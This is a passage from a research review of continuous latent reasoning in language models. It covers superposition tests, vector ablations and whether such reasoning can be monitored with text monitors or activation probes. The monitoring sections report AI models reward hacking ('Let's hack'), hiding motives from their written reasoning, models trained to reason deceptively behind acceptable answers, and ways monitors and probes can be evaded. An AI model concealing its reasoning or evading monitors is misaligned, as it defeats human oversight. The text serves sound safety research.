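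Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern by looking for it in a control model that lacks the supposed mechanism. They can also delete or replace a vector and rerun the later steps. If the answer stays the same, the vector was unnecessary, but it may still have had some influence, because the model may have another way to compute the answer. If the answer changes, the cause may simply be that the edit gave the later steps an input unlike any in training.

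### Soft and hard inputs in unmodified models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in unmodified models, fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch. They ran Soft Thinking on three unmodified models, including QwQ-32B, and applied the logit lens at five layers.

The first test compared soft reasoning with ordinary written reasoning on the same problems. At each layer, the entropy of the network's intermediate predictions was nearly identical for the two methods. It was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the end. If the network had kept several candidates active, soft tokens should have made these predictions more spread out.

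The two chains of reasoning could differ in content, so the team also changed one token at a time. Every 50 steps, they ran the network twice on the same history, once with the soft token and once with the embedding of its likeliest token. The internal states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The KL divergence between the two sets of logit-lens predictions was at most about 0.1, and fell to around 0.0001 in the middle layers. The middle-layer figure is weak evidence, because predictions there are spread out for either input, and two nearly flat distributions always have a small divergence.

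Even when the model's probability was spread across several possible next tokens, those tokens were often prepositions or punctuation marks. Mixing two kinds of opening bracket, for example, doesn't let the model explore two ways of solving a problem.

### Nearly hard tokens and more even blends

These similarities are less surprising given how little mixing there was, with an average entropy of only 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B's weights. The table shows how similar different blends are to their top token before the network processes them, if all embeddings are perpendicular and equally long:

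| Blend | Entropy in nats | Cosine similarity to the top token |
|---|---|---|
| 96% and 4% | 0.17 | 0.999 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Three tokens, equal weights | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Fifteen tokens, equal weights | 2.71 | 0.26 |

For a typical soft token, the two inputs were therefore almost the same from the start, so a similarity of 0.996 would be unsurprising even in a network that preserved mixtures perfectly. The average also hides the minority of well-mixed tokens, which are the ones that matter for superposition.

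The team's tests with even blends are more informative because the weights don't indicate which token was likeliest. These tests gave equal weight to the 3, 10 or 15 likeliest tokens in QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B. The entropy profiles again resembled those for hard tokens, and the middle-layer predictions stayed close to those for the likeliest token alone. A network that favors the likeliest token in an even blend has to identify it from the context.

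But blending three tokens equally did change how the model behaved. QwQ-32B scored 94.0% on MATH-500, compared with 97.1% for hard tokens, and its reasoning was 25% longer. If the network had treated each blend exactly like its most likely token, neither figure should have changed much, so the other tokens seem to have had a harmful effect. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that the first candidate in a 60/40 blend came to dominate the later layers.

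### Why pretraining might favour one token

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse to pretraining. Next-token prediction rewards a model for putting high probability on one token, and they argue that this teaches it to keep tokens distinct internally. The model then treats a blend of tokens as the nearest familiar token.

In one experiment, Pythia-1B received equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. In the trained model, the entropy of the predictions fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the blend. In the same network with random weights, the entropy stayed near the maximum. Across checkpoints saved during pretraining, the final-layer entropy fell gradually.

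This shows that pretraining makes predictions more confident, but not that the network has picked one token from the blend. A network with random weights is uncertain about any input, including hard tokens. A trained network could combine the candidates and still confidently predict a continuation that fits them all. To tell whether it has picked one candidate or combined them, researchers have to compare the output for the blend with the output for each candidate, as Wu and colleagues did.

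The team also trained small models from scratch on written reasoning and then switched them to Coconut. These models still showed signs of superposition, which suggests that next-token training isn't the whole cause. Image classifiers trained with mixup also represent blended pictures between the classes in their last layer, so how a network handles a blend depends partly on its training objective.

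### Fine-tuned Coconut on logic puzzles

For the second group, the team fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut on ProsQA, the puzzles about finding a path through a graph. They then removed all the vectors and checked which of the two possible answers the model found more probable:

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
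| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Removing the vectors lowered performance by at most one point. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that their training stages worked almost as well when nothing replaced the deleted steps.

The team also passed GPT-2's hidden states through its output layer to see which points in the graph were most probable at each step. With written reasoning, the correct next point dominated at first, and the final answer dominated at the last step. With Coconut, the final answer dominated from the beginning. The model seems to compute the answer while processing the question, then carry it through the vectors unchanged.

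The vectors may still matter for a few questions. The model answered 17 of 500 test questions correctly with its vectors and incorrectly without them. For these questions, the final answer had only about 25% to 35% of the probability during the reasoning steps. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, an earlier version of the study, reported 96.6% accuracy without vectors.

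ProsQA may also be easier than it looks. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, point out that its correct destinations tend to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong ones. A model can use this cue to guess the answer without following any path. Changing the number of incoming edges while keeping the right answer the same strongly affected the accuracy of small models that answered directly or used pause tokens. Cheng and Zhang did not test the fine-tuned models in the table, but those models could have learned the same cue.

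### Small models trained from scratch

The third group gave a different result. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. The models learned to predict the first point on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. The paper's main results come from single runs, and its appendix adds averages over three runs:

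| Layers | With vectors, one run | Vectors removed, one run | With vectors, three runs | Vectors removed, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7% | 54.4% |

In the two-layer case, removing the vectors cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% in one run, and by an average of 65 percentage points over three runs, so these models depended on their vectors. At intermediate steps, the correct next point usually had the most probability, but other neighbouring points kept a substantial share, which is the pattern superposition would produce.

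The size of the drop may overstate how much the model used the vectors to search. Guessing between two candidates would give 50%, so a model that scored 13.8% did worse than chance. The model may also have used the number of vectors to decide which point to name. If it learned to name the third point after three vectors, it might name one near the start when it has none.

The three-run averages suggest that adding layers does lead to shortcuts, although the main text says it doesn't. With eight or twelve layers, removal lowered the score by only 15 to 17 points on average, though results with twelve layers varied widely between runs. The final answer also appeared early in these deeper models, as it did in fine-tuned GPT-2.

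### Why embedding width matters

The hand-built solutions to graph search need at least one dimension per point, or about 28 for these puzzles. The trained two-layer models needed far more:

| Embedding dimensions | With vectors | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| 128 | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 75.4% | 27.2% |
| 384 | 91.6% | 57.8% |
| 768 | 96.7% | 32.0% |

The vectors hardly helped at 64 dimensions, and a twelve-layer model of the same width reached only 68.3%. Extra layers can't easily make up for a narrow vector, because the vector has to hold everything the model carries from one step to the next.

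The team also compared models with the same total number of parameters, making them narrower as they added layers. Accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers and 768 dimensions to 72.4% with twelve layers and 320 dimensions. The team attributes this drop to width, but twelve-layer models with the full 768 dimensions averaged only 71.7%, and eight-layer models scored about the same at 384 dimensions as at 768. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the extra depth. The evidence that width matters comes from comparisons that changed only the width of two- and four-layer models.

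The necessary width also depends on the training. Cheng and Zhang's four-layer models with 256 dimensions were nearly perfect on problems of the length they trained on, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' four-layer model of the same width scored 66.6% on a similar task.

### The same patterns without feedback

Hao and colleagues had interpreted Coconut's vectors as a breadth-first search. As the model produced more vectors, probability moved towards the branches that led to the answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether this pattern depends on feeding hidden states back. They trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways, including two controls:

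- **Pause tokens.** The model goes through Coconut's training stages, but learned pause tokens replace the vectors, so no hidden state returns as input.
- **Disturbed stages.** The model feeds its hidden states back as usual, but 30% of the time it trains on an example from a different stage.

In GPT-2, the pause-token model showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut. Disturbing the training stages reversed the pattern even though the feedback stayed in place, so the pattern seems to come from the stages rather than the feedback.

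A similar problem affected arithmetic, where earlier work had decoded intermediate results from CODI's vectors and treated them as the model's working. In GPT-2, the pause-token model produced such results more often than CODI, although it was much less accurate. The match between the order of the decoded results and the order of the written steps also weakened quickly in every model.

The team then removed the vectors or pause tokens:

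| Model and training | ProsQA | Removed | GSM8K | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, disturbed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Llama, pause tokens | 99.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
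| Llama, disturbed stages | 99.8% | 99.8% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama, CODI | 99.8% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

Solving ProsQA again took almost no vectors, but Coconut and CODI lost 16 to 28 points on GSM8K, so the ProsQA results can't be generalized to all continuous reasoning.

These losses are hard to interpret. Llama lost 23 points without its pause tokens, even though they are the same inputs for every question. The model may need the extra positions for its calculations, or it may fail because the format changed. GPT-2 with disturbed stages did better without its vectors, perhaps because mixed training had preserved its ability to reason in writing. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 reached when trained on written reasoning alone.

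### Tests that restore or alter the vectors

Aswal and colleagues also tried putting the right vectors into a run with the wrong question. They restored some of the internal states from the original run and measured how far the output returned to normal:

$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL after restoring}}{\text{KL before restoring}}$$

The effect is the fraction by which restoring vectors or internal states reduces the divergence from the original output, so a fall from 2.0 to 0.5 is an effect of 0.75. On ProsQA, restoring the vectors had no effect, while restoring the question's internal states had a strong one. On GSM8K, restoring all the vectors together had the largest effect for GPT-2 with Coconut or CODI, although restoring single vectors had little effect. In the Llama model, CODI's vectors still had a strong effect, but Coconut's had much less.

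The team also looked for the directions within each vector that most affected the loss. On GSM8K, removing these directions lowered accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions didn't. On ProsQA, removing them made no difference, but greatly amplifying them changed GPT-2's answers more often than amplifying random ones. The team concludes that models use their vectors to varying degrees, so a yes-or-no question about use is too simple. However, multiplying part of a vector by up to 100 takes it far outside its normal range, so the amplification result shows only that the vector can disturb the answer, not that it normally helps to produce it.

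Other interventions also suggest that some vectors matter. When Li and colleagues set one of six vectors to zero, 10% to 20% or more of the GSM8K answers changed in several models, compared with mostly under 10% on commonsense questions. The most important step was often in the middle. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also tested whether altering vectors predictably controlled the output. Aswal and colleagues summarise its findings as evidence that early vectors are structured and that researchers can steer the model through them.

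### Swapping reasoning between questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, are more sceptical. They trained four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on a set of logic puzzles, using five Coconut vectors per question. Then they gave the models exam questions from MMLU and exchanged the reasoning between questions:

| Model | Written reasoning | After swap | Coconut | After swap | Coconut answers changed |
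|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping the written reasoning greatly reduced accuracy, while swapping the vectors barely affected it. Swapping the vectors still changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but in most models the changes were about as likely to help as to hurt.

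The team also tried to steer the models towards a particular personality. They trained a probe to detect it in the internal states, then made the smallest change that would alter the probe's result. Changing the states for written reasoning raised the share of answers with the intended personality from 8–31% to 47–100%, while changing the vectors moved it by less than five points. The team used a similar method to try to make the models answer harmful requests. On the two LLaMA models, changing the written reasoning worked about half the time, and changing the vectors worked at most 5% of the time. On Qwen, the rates were 12% for written reasoning and 10% for the vectors.

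Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders. Their tests support this for these models and tasks, but the comparison with written reasoning is uneven. Written reasoning can state an answer outright, so a model given swapped text may just copy the wrong answer from it. Written reasoning also usually contains many more tokens than the five vectors, which leaves more places to intervene. The models had also learned to use vectors on logic puzzles, so the vectors may have been of little use on exam questions that mostly test knowledge.

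### The shortcut tests

The same team tested whether Coconut learns superficial cues. They trained LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU questions in which option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested it on balanced questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced data.

One experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and added to each training question a passage that gave information about the correct answer without stating it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the added passage was about the correct answer, 13% with no added passage, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

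These results show that Coconut training doesn't prevent shortcuts, but not whether it encourages them. The team reports no matching model trained on written reasoning with the same misleading data, and such a model might learn the same cues. The team notes that errors caused by the passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced vectors. But the second round also gave the model more practice with the misleading passages.

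### Where parallel search has appeared

Cheng and Zhang's experiments give the strongest causal evidence that a network can use vectors to search. They trained five versions of a small network from scratch on 400,000 graph problems that took three to six steps, then tested them on problems that took seven to twelve. Two versions fed their hidden states back into the network and learned without examples of the intermediate steps. These two did best on the longer problems, and the version trained on written reasoning did worst.

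One of the two versions had to answer from its six vectors alone, with no access to the question. The researchers paired problems that differed only in where two edges led, which changed the correct answer. They then moved a vector from one problem's run into the other's and let the model continue. If the vectors track a search outward from the starting point, a change near the start should affect the answer through early vectors, and a change further away only through later ones. This pattern was clear in the version that had to rely on its vectors, weaker in the version that could still consult the question, and absent with pause tokens.

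They also identified the parts of the network responsible. Eight of its 20 attention heads and feed-forward layers were enough to match the full network's choice on 90.9% of new problems, compared with 55.8% for eight parts chosen at random. One attention head compared the current vector with the starting points of the edges and retrieved where those edges led. A feed-forward layer then helped select what to pass on. Zhu and colleagues' hand-built transformer works in much the same way.

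The evidence that several branches are active at once is less direct. The vectors' similarities to one another matched those between the sets of points at each distance from the start, but this shows only that the information can be decoded from the vectors, not that the model uses it. The transplants mainly tested whether the correct chain could be redirected. A more direct test of parallel search would remove one branch from a vector and check whether the model still followed the others.

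Training on blended targets may also produce parallel search. On signed sums and the Game of 24, Suleymanzade and colleagues allowed only as many vectors as the search had levels, too few to explore every path one at a time. MUX still scored highest on both tasks. Gozeten and colleagues' method, which was designed to track several lines of reasoning, came second with 98.9% and 85.0%. Models that answered directly scored 68.4% and 74.4%, so some problems don't need a search. These tests measured accuracy, and confirming how the models reached their answers would require intervening on the vectors.

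### Training methods still to test

Soft-token reinforcement learning is a major gap in this evidence. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say they did not examine Butt and colleagues' method. That method starts from a pretrained model, so the same preference for one token might persist, but training over hundreds of soft steps could also weaken it. The accuracy results give little reason to expect superposition, because nearly hard tokens with added noise worked about as well as real blends. Replacing each soft token with its most likely token, in models trained with soft tokens and models trained with hard ones, would show whether soft training had taught the network to use the rest of the blend.

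If ordinary pretraining causes the collapse, models pretrained with soft tokens, such as PonderLM and LIFT, should be less prone to it, because they learn from predicted distributions while their basic representations are still forming. Their lower perplexity suggests that feeding predictions back in is useful, but it doesn't show whether the models process several candidates at once or mainly benefit from getting their top prediction back as input.

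## Whether continuous reasoning can be monitored

A model that feeds back its hidden states leaves no written reasoning to check, but researchers have detected some unwanted behaviour in such models by training probes on their activations. On mathematics problems, a probe did about as well as a monitor that read written reasoning. But these experiments used small models that the researchers had deliberately trained to show the behaviour, and the probes needed labelled examples of it. There seem to be no similar tests of models that reason in soft tokens.

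### What each method leaves to read

| What the model takes in when it runs | Examples | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tokens | Soft Teacher Forcing, and Butt and colleagues' models in hard mode | The written reasoning |
| A written token plus some of the prediction | Mixture of Inputs, CoTS, LIFT | The written reasoning and the weights of each blend |
| Soft tokens | Soft Thinking, *SofT-GRPO* | The most likely token at each step and the other weights |
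| Hidden states | Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT, MUX | Vectors, which need a probe or a translation |

This assumes an auditor with full access to the model. An ordinary user may see only the final answer in all four cases.

With soft tokens, the token weights at each step are a complete record of what the model feeds back, because they determine the input vector. If the method adds noise to the vector, the auditor needs to save the noise too. Joining the most likely token from each step gives a readable transcript but leaves out the smaller weights. For example, a blend of 60% *tea*, 30% *coffee* and 10% *water* and a blend of 60% *tea*, 10% *coffee* and 30% *water* would both appear as *tea*, although a model could respond to them differently.

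In unmodified models, a transcript of the top tokens probably omits little, since a soft token usually produces nearly the same internal states as its top token. Training with soft tokens could change this, because a reward for correct answers doesn't favour putting the important information in the top token. Researchers could test this by giving one monitor the top tokens and another the full weights, then comparing how much each detects.

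An auditor can record every number in a hidden state as well, but those numbers don't correspond to weights on words.

### The case for keeping reasoning in words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why written reasoning is useful for safety. An automated monitor can read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so the developer can block or review the action. For instance, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Training often rewards only the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

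The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its text. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and some tasks are too long for them to do without writing it out. The second reason is stronger, but it depends on the architecture. Within a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and it can return to the lower layers only through the tokens the model writes. Coconut's vectors can also carry information back, so a model can do several times as much sequential computation before it has to write anything.

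Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut as a design that could remove the safeguard of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They think the most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, would probably require extended planning, but they leave that question open.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In its *Issue Brief* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, other things being equal. The Forum says this preference should last until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals, and accepts that other considerations may override it.

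The issue became more pressing in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used *recurrent depth*, which repeats layers before writing each token. Some safety researchers were alarmed, according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that Astra, unlike Coconut, does not build up a hidden state over a whole response.

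Outsiders have little information to check such assurances against. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report externally verified information on how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends disclosing four indicators of how well monitoring works, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

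### The flaws of written reasoning

Written reasoning is already unreliable to some extent, which makes losing it matter less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models left out what had influenced them, justified decisions after making them, or didn't mention that they had exploited a flaw in their reward. Korbak and colleagues also accept that the text is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning.

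However, a monitor doesn't need a complete record, only enough information to detect one kind of behaviour. This information can be available even when nobody understands how the model reached its decision. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. When the models reasoned about security vulnerabilities, the team found evidence that certain internal representations influenced the output, but a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common label. When the models received a hint from an authority, the reverse happened. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact cause.

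Written reasoning can also become less informative without a switch to vectors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning reveals substantially less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. It also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI is confident that architectural changes didn't cause this.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to combine text monitors with activation monitors.

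These problems are a good argument against relying on text alone, but they don't make reasoning in vectors any safer. A model that reasons in vectors can also leave its motives out of its answer, and a monitor then has no reasoning text to search for them. How much a monitor can learn from activations matters for both kinds of model.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira and colleagues compared monitors on models that reason in words, in vectors or not at all. They asked each question twice, the second time adding a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. If $\hat y_0$ is the model's answer without the hint, $\hat y_1$ its answer with the hint and $h$ the suggested answer, the model relied on the hint when

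$$\hat y_1 \ne \hat y_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat y_1 = h.$$

Suppose we ask a model how many days John needs to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, once without a hint and once with a hint that gives the correct answer, 60. By this definition, the model relied on the hint if it answers 45 without it and 60 with it, but not if it answers 60 both times.

The hints were always correct, which makes reliance on them harder for a monitor to detect. If a hint were wrong, a model would rarely give that answer by itself, so a monitor could detect reliance by checking whether the answer matched the hint. When the hint is correct, the model could also have reached the matching answer by solving the problem.

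The team used four versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in vectors. The published CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't exploit the hints on GSM8K. Adding a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The team therefore fine-tuned all four versions to use hints, and during training saved copies of each that relied on the hints to different degrees. By the end of training, CODI was right 94.5% of the time with a hint and 54.4% without one.

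Each monitor saw only the run with the hint:

- **Exact match** flags every answer that agrees with the hint. For the final CODI model, more than half of its flags would be false alarms.
- **A prompted language model**, Qwen3-14B, reads the written reasoning and judges whether the hint steered the answer.
- **A fine-tuned language model** learns from labelled examples. It reads the question and the visible output, and in some tests also a translation of the vectors into text.
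- **A probe** learns from the same kind of labels but reads the model's activations at the answer tokens.

The translations came from the logit lens, which gave the ten most likely tokens for each vector, and from SIM-CoT's decoder, which turned each vector into a written step.

### Results on mathematics and question answering

The scores are AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The team trained the monitors on GSM8K's mathematics problems and on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. It also tested them on SVAMP's word problems and on SIQA, which contains questions about social situations.

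| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Visible text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answers | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Visible text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Visible text | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit-lens translation | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
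| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Visible text | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens translation | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder translation | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The GSM8K and ECQA figures come from adding the reported average drops back to the transfer scores, so they could be off by 0.01 because of rounding. The monitors that read text are the fine-tuned ones. The prompted monitor, which needed no labels, scored 0.88 on GSM8K and 0.67 on ECQA for the model with written reasoning. Exact match scored between 0.56 and 0.74 throughout.

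On GSM8K, the text monitor scored 0.92 when the reasoning was written out and 0.81 for either vector model, whose reasoning was hidden. The logit-lens translation recovered most of the loss, and the probe did slightly better than the translation.

Written reasoning helped detect hint reliance on mathematics problems because, when the model relied on a hint, its last written step often contradicted its answer. In one case, the last step worked out to 80, but the model gave the hinted answer, 60. The last step and the answer disagreed in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it did not.

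On ECQA, the written reasoning contained none of the answer's main words in only 26% of the hint-reliant cases, compared with 7% of the others. Several explanations can support the same answer to a commonsense question, so the model could easily write a plausible one for the hinted option. When the team forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from random questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

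Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in words or vectors. The GSM8K and ECQA results broadly support this, but the SIQA results support it less. When the monitors moved from ECQA to SIQA, the probe's score fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for the other two models. On SIQA, the probe was hardly better than guessing for SIM-CoT. If a developer can't collect labels for every kind of question, the way the model reasons may matter a good deal.

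### Why probes did better than translations

The answer-token probe was the most consistent monitor overall, although for SIM-CoT on ECQA it was only about level with the text monitors. Of the positions that influenced the probe, the predicted answer usually had the most influence, probably because a model's internal state when it writes "60" depends on whether it worked out the number or copied it.

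The probe therefore doesn't need to follow the reasoning, and it also worked on the model that did no reasoning. Its success is good evidence that a monitor can detect hint reliance without readable reasoning, but not that anyone can read the vectors. Such a monitor also gets its signal when the model answers, whereas written reasoning can reveal a plan earlier.

The team also trained probes on the reasoning alone. On GSM8K, the probes mostly beat the logit-lens translation for the vector models, but the text monitor mostly beat the probes for written reasoning. Scores on ECQA were generally lower.

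Turning the vectors back into text failed most clearly on ECQA. When asked where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, SIM-CoT chose Fort Knox, as the hint suggested, but its decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" for several of the vectors. The same sentence appeared for questions about buying fish and finding snakes. The logit lens was no more informative. For CODI, the most common tokens it produced were *typically*, *especially* and *generally*. One reason may be that the vectors contain little to translate, since earlier studies found that removing them doesn't lower accuracy on such questions.

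On GSM8K, the translations often contained numbers from the right calculation. For a question about selling duck eggs, the correct steps are 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. SIM-CoT's decoder gave 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, but also 16 − 9 = 7 (twice), 16 × 2 = 32 and 24 − 8 = 16. A reader couldn't tell which of these the model had used. The decoder raised the monitor's score only from 0.81 to 0.83. Even a clear translation would need checking, because similar decoded patterns appear in control models that have no feedback.

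### Detecting harmful reasoning behind acceptable answers

A model could also reason towards something harmful and still give a harmless answer. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a model to do this to test whether a probe could detect the harmful reasoning. The model was the smallest GPT-2, trained with Coconut's stages on short stories about social situations. Each story came with one line of reasoning that led to a decent action and another that considered deception or harm. The model learned to follow one or the other depending on a cue in the prompt.

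In the condition of most interest, the model had learned to do the harmful reasoning and still give an acceptable answer. Its answers were acceptable in 91.7% of 1,000 test cases, compared with 94.2% under normal conditions, so a monitor that read only the answers would have had almost no evidence of the harmful reasoning.

Ramjee trained a separate linear probe on each of the six vectors, using conditions in which the answers did differ. He then tested the probes on the hidden case, where the answers looked alike and guessing would give 50%:

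| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where answers differed | 97.2% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy where answers looked alike | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

The transfer matters because a developer looking for hidden misbehaviour may have labels only for misbehaviour that appeared in the output. The signal was strongest in the first vector and had nearly disappeared by the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the harmful action early and then suppresses it, so monitors should focus on the early steps.

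A simpler possible explanation is that the probes learned to detect traces of the cue for harmful reasoning instead of the reasoning it set off. The cue was present in one half of each comparison and absent from the other, both when Ramjee trained the probes and when he tested them. Its traces might also be strongest in the first vector, which comes soonest after the prompt, and fade later. Adding a cue that doesn't affect the model's reasoning would help separate the two explanations. If the probes reacted to that cue as well, they would be detecting an unusual prompt.

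The study also didn't test whether altering the vectors changes the answers. The model can still attend to the prompt while it generates its answer, so the harmful behaviour might not depend on the vectors.

Ferreira and colleagues found the clearest signal at the answer, while Ramjee found it at the start of the reasoning. These results are compatible because relying on a hint changes the answer, whereas Ramjee's conditions produced similar answers. A developer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would therefore have to monitor the whole run.

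### From small experiments to real use

The models in these studies had 124 million and one billion parameters and reasoned in about six vectors. In both studies, the researchers trained the behaviour in so that they would know when it occurred. Accidental misbehaviour, or misbehaviour in a much larger model, may leave a weaker or more scattered trace. Labels are also harder to get outside an experiment. Ferreira and colleagues could label each case by rerunning the question without the hint, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a model secretly considered deceiving someone.

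Accuracy on balanced tests also overstates how useful a probe would be when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and Ramjee's best probe is right 89.4% of the time on harmful and harmless runs alike. In 10,000 runs, it would catch about nine of the ten harmful ones but also flag about 1,060 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would flag fewer harmless runs but miss more harmful ones.

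A model might also learn to evade the probe. Ferreira and colleagues note that training against a monitor can teach a model to obscure its written reasoning, and that other researchers have fooled probes. They leave open whether vectors would still reveal hint reliance after reinforcement learning.

Both studies used hidden states, so their results may not carry over to embedding mixtures. Soft tokens should be easier to monitor because each one comes with a list of words and weights, but this has not been shown.

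### Does training on blends change later written reasoning?

Training on soft tokens could change how well a model's later written reasoning reflects what the model does. No published study seems to have tested this. Fahes and colleagues measured only accuracy, and Butt and colleagues measured accuracy, likelihoods and entropy.

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of training, in which Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to reason in fewer words. A language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer and whether a person could follow it. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. Reasoning can therefore remain good enough to solve a problem while losing information that a monitor might need.

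The loss was partly reversible. The team gave the model further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output. For question $x$, reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$ with $|o_i|$ tokens, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right],$$

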